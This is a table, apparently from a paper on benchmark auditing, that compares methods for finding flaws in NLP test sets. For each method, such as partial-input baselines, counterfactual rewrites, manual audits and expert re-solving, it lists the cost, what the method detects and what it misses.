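| Trivial baseline, such as the most common label or an article's first three sentences | Minutes | Scores that require no skill | That a test on which it fails has no subtler clues |
| Counting words against labels | Minutes | Single words that predict the answer | Whether models use them |
| Item-total correlation | Results from dozens of systems | Items that strong systems miss and weak ones pass | Whether an item is faulty or needs a different skill |
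| Correlation with other benchmarks | Results from dozens of systems | Overlap with general capability, or disagreement between tests of one skill | Why the scores agree |
| Prompting a model with only part of each item | One extra run | Answers available from the question, the options or memory | Whether the model used a clue or real knowledge |
| Swapping the query or document, or removing evidence | A few runs | Parts of the input that a model does not use | Whether its answers are good, or whether other models need those parts |
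| Truncation and retrieval curves | Several runs | Questions that a few passages can answer | Whether a low score means that more text is necessary or that the search failed |
| Rating demands with a language model | Up to 18 ratings per item | Missing skills, unwanted skills and a narrow range of difficulty | Ways of answering without those skills |
| Retraining without the query or another part of the input | Training runs | Faint clues spread over many items, and queries that add little on average | Whether a model with the full input relies on the clues |
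| Manual audit of a sample | Hours or days of reading by at least two people | Wrong references, irrelevant queries and garbled text | Patterns across items, and rare faults |
| Rewriting items so that the answer changes | A few minutes of expert work per item | Models that keep giving the old answer | Skill beyond the changes that the editors tried |
| Having people answer with limited time or text | Several paid readers per item | Questions that people can answer without the full text | How a model answers them |
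| Having experts solve the items again | Up to a day or more per item | Wrong answer keys | Mistakes that the experts share with the key |
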